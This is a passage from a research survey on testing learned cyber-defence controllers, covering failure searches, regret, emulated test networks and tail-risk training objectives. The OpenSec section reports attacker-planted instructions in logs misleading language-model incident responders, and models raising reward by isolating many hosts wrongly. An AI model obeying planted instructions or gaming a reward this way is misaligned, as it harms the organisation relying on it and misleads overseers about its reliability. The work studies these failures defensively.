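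The obvious remedy for a lazy agent is to reward each agent for its own zone. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues tried this in CAGE Challenge 4, along with a hybrid of individual and team rewards. Over five runs, the shared reward gave substantially better mean returns than either alternative. They suggest that agents with fewer responsibilities received too little feedback from individual rewards. This is a good argument for using the shared reward to raise the team's mean return, but it does not rule out a lazy agent because the comparison has no score for each agent.

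King and colleagues don't report such scores for KEEP either. They do show which actions each agent took. One spent much of its time analysing machines, while the other four concentrated on firewall rules. Action counts are a poor substitute for results, because an inactive agent may be neglecting its zone or may have nothing to do. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator's log records Sleep, the action of doing nothing, when an agent is still busy with an earlier command, so a busy agent can appear idle.

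The standard tools make more detailed measurement difficult. Rice and colleagues found that the function meant to break the reward down by machine fails with an error, and that the evaluation log omits both the reward at each step and the true state of the network. A researcher would have to add code to record compromises by zone. A simple further test is to replace one trained agent at a time with one that always sleeps, and measure the change in the team's return and in that zone's losses. If neither changes, the agent contributed nothing in those scenarios, although it might still matter against an attacker who chose its zone. PUNCH Cyber's rule largely avoids the problem because it gives every agent the same routine.

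### Errors at connecting nodes

An average over all positions in a network can hide the fact that some matter more than others. Itkin (2026), in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, studied this problem in a simulation of content moderation, not network defence. The simulation has 240 users in separate communities joined by a few well-connected members, called bridges. Users post harmless, productive or dangerous material, and a regulator punishes whatever an imperfect classifier labels dangerous.

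Itkin compared a perfect classifier with one that wrongly labelled 20% of harmless and 35% of productive material as dangerous. The combined usefulness of all posts stayed between 2.211 and 2.216 across all the error patterns tested. Governance loss rose from 0.039 to 0.088. This measure adds up the dangerous activity missed at bridges, the productive activity suppressed there and the burden of enforcement.

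Part of this contrast comes from the choice of measures. The classifier's error rates were the same at every position, and governance loss rose because it gives more weight to errors at bridges. Usefulness depends on the true type of each post, which may make it insensitive to wrongful punishment. The result held for all 27 sets of weights Itkin tried, but each set reflects a judgement that bridges matter more.

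Itkin tested that judgement separately. When users influenced only their immediate neighbours, dangerous material from bridges spread no further than material from anyone else. When influence could pass through several people in turn, a user's position mattered a great deal, as long as communities had enough links between them and the material did not spread everywhere anyway. The number of a user's connections predicted the effect about as well as the more complicated measure used to define a bridge. An intruder who moves from machine to machine is more like the second case, so a tester of network defences could start by reporting missed attacks and unnecessary isolations separately for the most connected machines.

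## Evidence from deliberate searches for failure

The simulations described so far used random scenarios or a few scripted attackers. Suppose a controller fails badly only when three unusual conditions coincide, and each independently has a 1-in-20 chance of occurring in an episode. All three occur together in about one of every 8,000 episodes, so a test of 100 random episodes has about a 1% chance of including the combination. A tester can do better by searching, using earlier results to choose what to try next. If each condition alone slightly lowers the score, the tester can find them one at a time, with about 20 tries for each, or 60 in all.

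Searching is harder when failure is all or nothing, because thousands of identical successes give no hint of where to look.

### Learning from weaker controllers

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind studied two kinds of learned controller. One kept a simulated human body standing from a random starting posture, and the other drove a simulated car around a randomly generated track. A typical humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need to run over 300,000 random episodes, more than the controller had used in training, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

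Their search relies on a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability f(x) that the controller fails from starting condition x. The predictor cannot learn much from a finished controller that almost never fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained it on records from earlier in the controller's own training, when failures were common. The search then works as follows:

1. Draw many starting conditions at random.
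2. Run the controller from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. Stop if the controller fails. Otherwise draw a new set and repeat.

For the median humanoid controller, the search found a fall after 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed. For driving, it needed 5 episodes, 198 times fewer than the roughly 1,000 needed by random testing. The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

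The method assumes that a controller's failures late in training resemble its earlier ones. The predictor can be wrong about the overall failure rate as long as it ranks the starting conditions correctly by risk of failure, but it will probably miss a weakness that appears only near the end of training. Rerunning the starting conditions that caused failures in training needs less computation and also usually outperformed random testing. It found no failures in one humanoid controller, which had learned to handle those cases but still failed in others.

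A search finds failures without showing how common they are. Suppose 1% of starting conditions are dangerous, and the controller fails in 20% of those and never elsewhere, so its true failure rate is 0.2%. A tester who takes half of 1,000 episodes from the dangerous conditions will see about 100 failures, a raw rate of 10%. Importance weighting corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ

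Here cᵢ is 1 if episode i fails and 0 if not, and w(xᵢ) is the natural probability of the episode's starting condition divided by that condition's probability in the test. The tester made dangerous conditions 50 times as common as they naturally are, so each failure counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is then 2 failures in 1,000 episodes, or 0.2%.

The estimate becomes unstable if the predictor misses some dangerous conditions. In this example, a failure in the supposedly safe conditions would have a weight of 1.98, so a single one would double the estimate. A test that happened to include none would underestimate the rate. Even so, the humanoid tests needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid controller.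 Random testing recorded no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. The version they chose with the weighted method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

Calculating the weights requires knowing how often each case occurs naturally. A tester knows this for the network layouts in a simulator, but not for the decisions of a human attacker.

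### Simple mazes that defeated strong agents

Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, from the same group at DeepMind, searched for failures in navigation in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, a 2019 workshop paper. On average, the agents they tested navigated computer-generated 3D mazes as well as people did. The researchers altered the structure of the mazes to lower the agent's expected reward, using only its scores on the mazes they tried. They found mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal, some of them surprisingly simple. Other agents also failed in these mazes, including ones with quite different neural networks.

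*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that random sampling almost never produced mazes in which an agent was likely to fail. In some of the mazes found by deliberate search, however, failure was nearly certain, and it stayed likely after the researchers removed many of the walls. An average over random mazes therefore did not reveal a severe and easily reproduced weakness. The failures also transferred between agents, which is relevant to security because it suggests that someone could find a controller's weakness by studying a similar one.

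A tester has more trouble telling whether a bad result was avoidable in a computer network under attack than in a maze with few walls, which an agent clearly should have solved.

### Regret and lowest reward

Regret measures how much of a bad result was avoidable. In a scenario e, it is

R(e) = J(best policy; e) − J(controller; e)

where J is the expected return. Suppose that during a network outage a controller scores 5 where 6 was possible, and that on a usable network it scores 40 where 100 was possible. A search for the lowest reward selects the outage, where even a perfect controller would gain only one point. A search for the highest regret selects the usable network, where the controller lost 60 points that it could have had.

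Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret to generate training tasks. They point out that a program rewarded only for lowering an agent's score has an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the maze-building program for the difference between the two agents' scores. If a maze is impossible, both agents fail and the program gets no reward. They trace the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Searching for the lowest reward corresponds to an older rule by Abraham Wald, which judges each option only by its worst outcome.

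Regret measures the controller's performance, not the organisation's total risk. The outage has a regret of only 1, but it may still be the organisation's worst day, and the remedy might be a second internet connection.

The best achievable return is usually unknown, so testers compare the controller with a reference policy, and a poor choice of reference can distort the result. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, a 2021 paper that builds on PAIRED, notes that the method may measure regret only relative to the second agent. PAIRED also compares the second agent's best attempt with the first agent's average, so chance variation in returns raises the measured regret. KEEP's returns have a standard deviation of 36.5 points between replays of the median CAGE Challenge 4 scenario. If they are normally distributed, comparing the best of four replays with the average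 would give KEEP a regret of about 38 points against itself.

A different problem arises when the reference policy uses information that the defender lacks. Suppose an intruder is on one of two servers, the sensor data don't show which, and there is time to save only one. In each case, some policy saves the right server, but a defender who has to guess will be wrong half the time. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that regret can therefore remain high even when an agent is already doing as well as its observations allow.

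### How ReGuard searches

ReGuard is the most developed search of this kind for network controllers. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) built it at Princeton and describe it in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*. They tested it on three learned controllers, none of which detects or responds to intrusions. Pensieve chooses the quality of each piece of a streamed video, Sage decides how fast a computer sends data over a shared connection (congestion control), and Park assigns incoming jobs to servers (load balancing).

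The operator first defines the feasible conditions, for example by capping packet loss or limiting how fast bandwidth can change. A scenario is a sequence of such conditions over time. An outer reinforcement learning search observes the controller and picks the next condition at each step. The search's reward is the controller's regret.

ReGuard calculates regret by running several established methods under the same sequence of conditions and using the best result as the reference. For Sage, these methods are the standard congestion-control algorithms BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Each runs in a separate copy of the simulated connection, so one algorithm's queues cannot affect another's. For Park, the methods are simple rules, such as sending each job to the server that would finish it soonest.

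The reference for Pensieve instead tries every combination of video qualities for the next few pieces and keeps the best. This search uses the actual bandwidth for those pieces, which Pensieve has to predict, so some of Pensieve's measured regret may be unavoidable for any real controller.

### The lower bound

Hè and colleagues prove that the regret in the scenario ReGuard finds, ẽ, satisfies

R(ẽ) ≥ max R(e) − ε − δ

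The maximum is over all feasible scenarios. The first error, ε, is how far the search falls short of the highest regret it could have found with its reference. The second, δ, is how far that reference falls short of the best policy in the true worst scenario. The proof also assumes that a worst scenario exists and that all returns are finite.

Suppose the search finds a measured regret of 60, with ε at 10 and δ at 5. The reference can't beat the best policy, so measured regret never overstates true regret, and the worst-case regret is at least 60. It is at most 60 + 10 + 5 = 75. The lower bound holds however poor the search was, provided the tester measured the returns accurately. The upper bound depends on ε, and Hè and colleagues don't prove that any particular search algorithm achieves a given ε. A search that finds little regret is therefore weak evidence that a controller is safe.

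"Best policy" here also means the best in a class the tester chooses. If the class contains only Sage's three standard algorithms, running all three makes δ zero, but an algorithm outside the class might still do better.

### The failures it found

The reported losses of 43–64% come from Park and Sage. Sage's mean gap was 63.8% in the scenarios from the search and 1.7% on ordinary test traffic. Park's was 43.5%, compared with 0.3%. Park's figure measures how much longer its completion times were than the reference's and reached 204% in one case, so it is not strictly a share of achievable performance. Pensieve's gap, which is on a logarithmic scale because long pauses in a video can make its score extremely low, was about 5,600 times as large in the search's scenarios as on ordinary traffic.

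Much of Sage's weakness was easy to find, since randomly varying the conditions already gave a mean gap of 40.7%. In Park, the strongest alternative to ReGuard searches for conditions in which the controller performs badly, without comparing it to a reference. It found a mean gap of 7.1%, about a sixth of ReGuard's. This fits the argument for regret, although the two methods also search in different ways.

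The individual failures were avoidable. When bandwidth suddenly fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its data in transit from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to regain half of the earlier level, while BBR took 0.05 seconds. Park sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time.

### Rules that correct the controller

ReGuard next compares the controller's actions with those of the successful reference. For states in high-regret episodes where the reference did better, it records whether the controller should have been more cautious or more aggressive. A rule-learning program turns these records into short conditions based on what the controller normally observes. One rule for Sage makes it send faster if packet loss is low but its recent sending rates are in the bottom tenth of their usual range. Each rule checks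 only the current observation. It makes a limited correction if its condition is met and otherwise leaves the controller's action unchanged.

The first set of rules reduced the gaps by 85% for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. Hè and colleagues then searched for new failures in the protected controllers and relearned the rules from all the evidence, three times in total. Sage's mean gap fell to 3.8%. Searching for new failures is a stronger test than replaying old ones because it can expose ways around the rules. The rules also helped in scenarios from other search methods, removing 90–99% of Sage's gap in two such sets but only 22% of Pensieve's in another.

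An alternative is to fine-tune the controller, which means training it further on the failures. An earlier version of the paper by Hè and colleagues gives the remaining gaps, shown here as multiples of the unprotected controller's gap, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Pensieve, found failures | Pensieve, ordinary | Sage, found failures | Sage, ordinary | Park, found failures | Park, ordinary |
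|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard's first rules | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on ReGuard's scenarios | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 9 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuning on scenarios from all search methods | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.49 | 15 | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| Training on progressively harder scenarios | 2.10 | 1.24 | 0.54 | 16 | 0.86 | 1.81 |

Fine-tuning narrowed the worst gaps for Sage and Park, but every version of it worsened performance on ordinary traffic. After fine-tuning on scenarios from all the search methods, Sage's gap on ordinary traffic was 0.136, almost as large as its gap of 0.141 in the failures the searches found. Hè and colleagues explain that a neural network uses the same weights for every input, so a change meant for one situation alters its behaviour in others.

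The comparison does not rule out retraining. The listed fine-tuning sets contain only scenarios from the search methods, not ordinary traffic, so some loss of performance on ordinary traffic was to be expected. Including both might have prevented part of that loss. ReGuard's rules, by contrast, take their thresholds from ordinary traffic.

### What intrusion response would require

ReGuard can replay the same sequence of bandwidths for every method because the controller does not affect bandwidth, but an intruder's moves depend on the defence. If one defender isolates a server and another leaves it connected, a recorded attack on that server makes sense only against the second. A scenario would have to specify the network, the intruder's starting point and the intruder's whole strategy, including how it reacts to the defence. Each reference would then face the same strategy, even though the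 moves would differ. The learned attacker in Silva's tests on CAGE Challenge 4 is a step towards such a scenario.

Even then, regret could mislead someone choosing between defenders. Suppose a search finds an attacker that makes the controller lose 70 points, while a reference loses only 10 to the same attacker, so the controller's regret is 60. That attacker was optimized against the controller, and a second search against the reference might find one that makes the reference lose 90. Regret against a fixed attacker helps find avoidable mistakes, but to choose a defender, the tester should run a separate search against each candidate and compare their worst losses.

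Starting two simulations from the same random seed doesn't keep them matched once the defenders act differently, so each comparison needs many replays to average out chance. If both defenders' returns varied as much as KEEP's, about 107 replays of each would reduce the standard error of the difference to 5 points. A search that tries thousands of scenarios will also tend to select ones in which the controller was just unlucky, so the tester should rerun the chosen scenario with new random numbers and report only the result of the rerun.

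Good references are also scarcer in network defence than in congestion control, which has decades of well-tested algorithms. Network defence has fixed playbooks, a few hand-written competition entries and other learned controllers. Some simple simulators are an exception. In Yawning Titan, the best defence is known for some settings, so a tester can calculate regret exactly. In CAGE Challenge 4, the leading rule-based teams and PUNCH Cyber's simple rule would be a natural portfolio of references.

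Measuring regret against a weak portfolio hides failures. If a controller scores 40 where 100 was possible and the portfolio's best reference scores 45, the measured regret is only 5. A planner with access to the simulator's true state could supply a second reference. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors* (2025) uses such a planner to separate an agent's mistakes from tasks that have no safe solution. If an ideal planner that could see the intruder scored 100, a better defender could have gained at least 5 points and at most 60. That range is wide but more informative than either figure alone.

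The feasible conditions would have to cover what the attacker knows, where it starts and how many attempts it gets. Otherwise a search may produce an implausible opponent. It may also exploit faults in the simulator, such as the dropped commands in CAGE Challenge 4. Because Restore penalties made up so much of KEEP's loss, a search based on total return could focus on scenarios with too many Restores and miss the loss of an important server. Separate searches for security harm and for disruption to users would avoid this.

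The runtime rules would be harder to transfer than the search. They depend on the current observation containing everything needed for the next decision, but a network defender may see no sign of an intruder who entered 50 steps earlier. Sage's corrections are also small changes in speed that it can reverse at its next decision, a hundredth of a second later, whereas a defender can't isolate a machine in similarly small steps. An intruder might also learn to avoid a fixed rule, or to trigger it against healthy machines. It would be safer to start with rules that hold back an unusually disruptive action or send it to an analyst for approval, and then to search the protected controller for failures again.

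## Evidence from emulated and live test networks

Every network-defence result so far comes from recorded traffic or from a simulator, where a break-in is only a change to stored values. An emulated network runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines (computers reproduced in software), and the attacker uses real tools against them. Each episode takes minutes or hours, so tests contain far fewer of them.

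### What emulation adds

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, draw on a workshop of 25 specialists to describe what simulators leave out. Real monitoring data is noisy and arrives late. Restoring a machine may take seconds or many minutes, and may fail, while attackers and users keep working. Some simulators also give the defender "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised hosts, which no real sensor could supply. A controller that relies on these simulator features can do very well in the simulator and behave unpredictably elsewhere. McFadden and colleagues, who found an average of 5.8 of their 11 methodological problems in each paper they reviewed, warn that this gap can create a false sense of security.

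Legitimate users also make intrusions harder to identify. In the test network Du and Kiekintveld (2026) built for *FOE-Dreamer*, an administrator's routine health check looks just like an attacker scanning for open ports, and a backup job logs in to the same server as the intruder at the same time. *FOE-Dreamer* also cites an early CybORG test in which policies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator.

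Emulation does not remove every artificial element. In the test networks below, the users and attackers are still programs.

### The cyber-range study

A cyber range is an emulated network for security exercises. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used one with 37 virtual machines, while earlier tests of this kind had fewer than ten. An automated attacker had two hours per episode. Its Guided version took the fastest route to a payroll server, and its Exploratory version chose targets more randomly. The defender received alerts every 30 seconds and could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network.

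Two of the defenders were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, one with perfect alerts and the other with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones for each attack step. A third followed a simple rule of acting against any machine with an alert, and a fourth did nothing. The score is the sum of a penalty for each machine the attacker controls and a penalty for each machine the defender has made unavailable. The study covers 134 episodes, about 30 per type of agent. The table averages the published results over both attackers, with and without simulated users.

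| Defender (lower is better) | Total cost | Attack cost | Defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained with alert errors | 6,350 | 2,540 | 3,810 |
| No action | 6,920 | 6,920 | 0 |
| Simple rule | 9,500 | 1,450 | 8,050 |
| Learned, trained on perfect alerts | 11,550 | 1,250 | 10,300 |

The agent trained with alert errors had the best mean score. The other learned agent stopped the attacker most effectively but shut down so much of the network that it had the worst total. The first agent scored only 570 points higher than taking no action, and with about eight episodes per combination of attacker and users, the standard error of that difference is roughly 670. The study therefore gives good evidence that the first agent performs better than the simple rule, but not that it performs better overall than taking no action.

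The results by condition vary much more. These are mean returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Defender | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users | Guided, no users | Guided, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained with alert errors | −7,779 (5,723) | −8,597 (4,745) | −3,214 (429) | −5,812 (694) |
| No action | −11,020 (826) | −10,875 (546) | −2,904 (133) | −2,883 (117) |
| Simple rule | −11,586 (1,737) | −12,157 (1,467) | −4,721 (514) | −9,525 (929) |
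| Learned, trained on perfect alerts | −12,422 (955) | −14,270 (1,181) | −6,307 (1,332) | −13,205 (1,569) |

Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender. That attacker took few valuable machines, so the penalties for unnecessary shutdowns were large by comparison. The best learned agent would match doing nothing only if attack losses were weighted about 1.25 times as heavily without users and 3.4 times as heavily with them. Users roughly doubled the rate of false alerts, from 1.7% to 3.3% per attack step at each time step. In the Guided tests, this agent's returns were 2,600 points lower with users, a drop large enough compared with the standard deviations that users lowered returns in almost all of those tests.

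The Exploratory results vary much more. Without users, the best agent's mean loss was 7,779 points, with a standard deviation of 5,723. Losses can't be negative, so the agent must have lost about 11,500 points in at least one of its roughly eight episodes, more than the average loss from doing nothing. The standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.9 between attack cost and defence cost, so in its bad episodes the agent usually lost more machines to the attacker and shut down more itself.

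Five people with experience in log analysis did the same task with simulated users present. Their mean returns were −2,875 against the Exploratory attacker and −2,956 against the Guided attacker, and their defence costs were much lower than those of any automated agent that acted. These results are encouraging for human operators, but the sample was small, with only two people facing one attacker and three facing the other.

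Nyberg and colleagues also describe faults that could have distorted the results. The attacker was broken for several rounds, and they credited the defenders with stopping it until they saw that the do-nothing agent did just as well. Some shutdown commands never ran because a queue was full, but the score still included the penalty for a defence from the moment the agent sent the command. An early version of the blocking action also cut off a machine's alerts, so the defender could not see what happened there.

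### The industrial-control study

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) studies operational technology (OT), the systems that run physical processes. It emulates a small plant with two water tanks, their controllers and three supervisory computers. The defender sees only counts of network packets and can reset a computer, a tank's control process or the whole system.

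Le and Stadler's best method, BF-PPO, keeps 500 guesses about how far the attack has got and updates them as new counts arrive. Of the two alternatives, one acted directly on the latest count and the other on the latest four. Each method faced three attackers. The Opportunistic attacker took the shortest path to the tanks, the Explorative attacker gathered information first, and the Adaptive attacker avoided recently reset components. BF-PPO performed best against all three and came close to a defender with full knowledge of the attack. It did worse in emulation than in simulation, which Le and Stadler expected because it had trained on a simplified model.

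Each pairing of defender and attacker ran for 20 episodes of 100 steps. At 30 seconds per step, each pairing took about 17 hours, and all nine took over six days. The results appear as box plots, without a CVaR or a catastrophic-episode rate, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the worst losses.

Running in real time also limited the model used for training. Le and Stadler estimate that measuring how packet counts depend on every combination of system state and defensive action would take about 100 million observations, or roughly a century at 30 seconds each. They collected 40,000 in 14 days and assumed that the counts depend only on the attacker's action. Their penalties are also simplified. Resetting the whole system carries a penalty of 12 points, barely more than one step with one corrupted tank. The model does not yet include operational safety, although an unnecessary full reset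 could be the worst event in an episode in a real plant.

### FOE-Dreamer

Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender, FOE-Dreamer, on the emulated network itself rather than in a separate simulator. The network had eight hosts, real software and scripted users. FOE-Dreamer learns to predict how the network will respond and trains mostly on those predictions. It also tries to infer which kind of attacker it faces. The Avoidant attacker leaves a host at the first sign of a decoy, while the Enticed attacker continues if the target looks valuable.

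An episode lasts about eight minutes, so even eight copies of the network running at once can complete at most about 4,300 episodes in three days of training. Le and Stadler ran 50,000 simulated training episodes in about an hour. The table gives the mean return over five training seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets.

| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
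| FOE-Dreamer | −48 (7) | −38 (5) |
| Rainbow, a standard learning method | −102 (20) | −76 (17) |
| IQN, another standard method | −118 (26) | −84 (21) |
| Expert rules | −138 (18) | −88 (15) |
| Random actions | −152 (28) | −242 (38) |
| No action | −178 (24) | −285 (32) |

FOE-Dreamer's lead is large against both attackers, but it had trained against both. The standard deviations are between seeds, so they do not rule out disastrous episodes. Du and Kiekintveld observed recurring failures. Sometimes the defender used both its decoys early and had none left when the attacker moved to a second host. Sometimes it alternately isolated and rebooted a machine while uncertain which attacker it faced, disrupting users for no benefit. Sudden bursts of user activity made its predictions worse, and it could not detect one route to administrator access until a scheduled task ran. Du and Kiekintveld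 left counting these failures to later work, so their frequency is unknown.

### Language models as responders

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four leading language models of January 2026 as incident responders. It used a simulator built from logs, alerts and emails, not an emulated network. Unlike in the test networks, some of the evidence contains instructions that the attacker planted to mislead the model. Each model played 40 episodes, with 15 steps per episode to investigate, isolate hosts, block domains or reset accounts.

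| Model | Mean reward | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes where it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

The model with the lowest reward made wrong containments in the fewest episodes, while GPT-5.2 had the second-highest reward despite making them in 33 of its 40 episodes. The scoring rules explain much of this. A correct containment earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, up to a cap, so a model can raise its reward by acting against many targets at once. Failing to contain the attack carries no penalty. Barnes concludes that total reward alone is not enough to decide whether a model is fit for deployment.

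Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint because it waited until about step 11 to act, compared with step 4 for GPT-5.2. But the last column suggests that its rate of wrong containments was low because it sometimes didn't act at all. Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 episodes, and when it did act, it was wrong about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. An organisation would need to know what happened in those 15 episodes before calling it the safer choice.

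### What 20 or 30 episodes can say about the tail

The estimated CVaR at 10% is the average loss over the worst two episodes in a test of 20, or the worst three in a test of 30. Suppose a defender normally loses 100 points but loses 1,000 in 5% of episodes, so its true CVaR at 10% is 550. A test of 20 episodes has a 36% chance of containing no 1,000-point loss, which would give an estimate of 100. It has a 38% chance of containing exactly one, which would give the correct estimate of 550, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which would give 1,000. A test of 30 episodes still has a 21% chance of containing none.

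If no catastrophe occurs, the 95% upper limit on the catastrophe rate is 14% after 20 episodes and 9.5% after 30. The 30 cyber-range episodes per agent cover two attackers, with and without users, so the limit for any one condition is higher. With only eight episodes in a condition, it is 31%.

Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1% requires 299 failure-free episodes, which would take from hours to a month to run, depending on the testbed.

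| Testbed | Time per episode | Time for 299 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | 2.5 hours, including half an hour to settle after a reset | 31 days |
| Industrial control | 50 minutes | 10 days |
| FOE-Dreamer | About 9 minutes, including a reset | 6 hours on eight copies |

A month of machine time is expensive but feasible for an organisation about to give a program control of its network, and running several copies in parallel would shorten it. If that is still not feasible, a tester could search for failures in a simulator and use the emulated episodes to test the worst ones. This would show whether those failures happen on real machines, but not how often they would arise naturally.

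### Controllers in operational use

Very little public evidence comes from the field, and none of the sources here gives a distribution of outcomes for a learned controller in operational use. Rice and colleagues know of no production defender whose response policy was learned through reinforcement learning. The closest example Hicks and colleagues describe is a British defence programme that moved an agent from a simulator to a test system of virtual machines and physical hardware. The programme had some success after a great deal of engineering.

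Controllers built with other kinds of machine learning are already in use. Microsoft sells one that isolates devices and disables user accounts during an attack. The company reports that, in production data, at least 99% of the detections behind its containment actions are correct, and that security staff can reverse every action. The 99% figure is useful evidence about the average detection, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses or how much damage incorrect detections cause. It would count wrongly isolating one laptop the same as wrongly disabling the only administrator's account during an emergency.

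Detectors have a somewhat better record. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) compares two versions of a detector on a production network of tens of thousands of systems. It reports that 53 of 83 alerts from the version that kept learning from analysts' verdicts were real attacks, compared with 43 of 150 from the fixed version. Analysts checked these alerts, but if each one had triggered an isolation, even the better version would have acted wrongly 30 times.

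Such field results are unusual even for programs that only sort alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from production or the field.

Ordinary field records may also miss deliberate abuse of the controller. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes attackers who imitate a serious intrusion so that the automated response locks an organisation out of its own systems. A controller that has never faced this attack could have an excellent record and still be vulnerable to it.

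## Training objectives that penalise bad outcomes

Most learned controllers are trained to maximise expected return. If controller A loses 10 points in 95% of episodes and 200 in the other 5%, and controller B loses 22 in every episode, A is better by this standard because its mean loss is 19.5. Some other objectives penalise large losses more heavily and so favour B. Training with them can make severe failures rarer or milder, but it usually worsens performance in ordinary episodes, and each objective addresses only some kinds of failure.

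### Why the average may be the wrong target

Tests under random conditions understate the danger from an attacker who looks for weak points. The Tribune's *IMF warns AI driven cyber threats could destabilize global financial markets* reports that the IMF warned in May 2026 that advanced AI models reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting weaknesses. The IMF expects this to make simultaneous attacks on widely used systems more likely.

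Intrusions also spread. Suppose an intruder starts on one machine and doubles the number of compromised machines every hour, while the defenders have a 40% chance each hour of stopping the intrusion before it doubles. On a network of 1,024 machines, the median intrusion reaches two machines, but the mean is about 17. The 0.6% of intrusions that take over the whole network account for 37% of that mean. Large incidents spread between organisations too. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 made up 99% of the recorded losses.

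Cyber losses show the same mix of many small cases and a few very large ones. The IMF reported in 2024 that most direct losses were around $0.5 million, but that the risk of losses of at least $2.5 billion had grown. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Among organisations with revenue below $2 billion, 66 of 8,936 claims (0.7%) reached $5 million, compared with 56 of 235 (24%) among larger organisations.

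Statisticians describe such distributions with a tail index a. For large losses, the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ, so a smaller index means a heavier tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, which would make a loss ten times as large only four or five times as rare. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied over 150 events that each hit several policyholders, and found that an event ten times as large was about 5.5 times as rare. But they measured size by the number of victims, not by money, and a lognormal distribution, whose extremes are rarer, fitted about equally well. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would occur once every 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate over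 resampled data is 621 years.

A tail index below 1 would make the mean loss infinite, because losses in each tenfold size range would add more to the mean than those in the range below. CVaR, the mean loss over a specified share of the worst cases, would then be infinite too. Real losses have a ceiling, such as the value of the organisation, but CVaR depends heavily on which ceiling is chosen. With an index of 0.7, raising a high ceiling tenfold roughly doubles the CVaR.

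There are two good reasons to train on an objective other than the mean loss. Some losses do harm out of proportion to their size, for instance by bankrupting a company. Such losses are also rare in training. In the example of the spreading intruder, a batch of 100 training episodes has a 55% chance of containing no complete takeover, and the average over such a batch will usually underestimate the expected loss. A heavy tail by itself doesn't justify a different objective, since the mean already counts the loss of 1,024 machines as 1,024.

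### What these objectives give up

A controller trained only on the tail can become very bad at everything else. CVaR at 5% ranks a controller that loses 199 points in every episode above A, which loses 10 in most of them. A common compromise is a weighted sum:

(1 − w) × mean loss + w × CVaR at 5%

This comes to 19.5 + 180.5w for A and 22 for B, so B is preferable once w exceeds 2.5/180.5, or about 1.4%. A small weight is enough because the two means are close. If B lost 60 points every time, w would have to exceed 22%.

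A weight of 1.4% has the same effect on this comparison as raising the chance of A's disaster from 5% to 6.3%. A test of 100 episodes is too small to distinguish those two rates. Even someone who cares only about the mean therefore can't be sure that A is better, and B may protect against disaster without lowering the mean.

In network defence, what counts as caution depends on the loss function. A cautious controller will isolate a host at the slightest sign of trouble if the loss mostly reflects compromised machines, but will rarely isolate anything if it mostly reflects downtime. In the cyber-range tests, one learned agent's shutdowns did more harm than they prevented. Penalising bad outcomes more heavily would not correct a loss function that gives the wrong relative weight to compromised machines and downtime.

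Training can protect only against bad cases the designer included. The winner of the second CAGE challenge was designed for both standard attackers but still failed badly when one of them slowed down. An objective based on the worse of its scores against the two standard attackers would not have revealed the problem.

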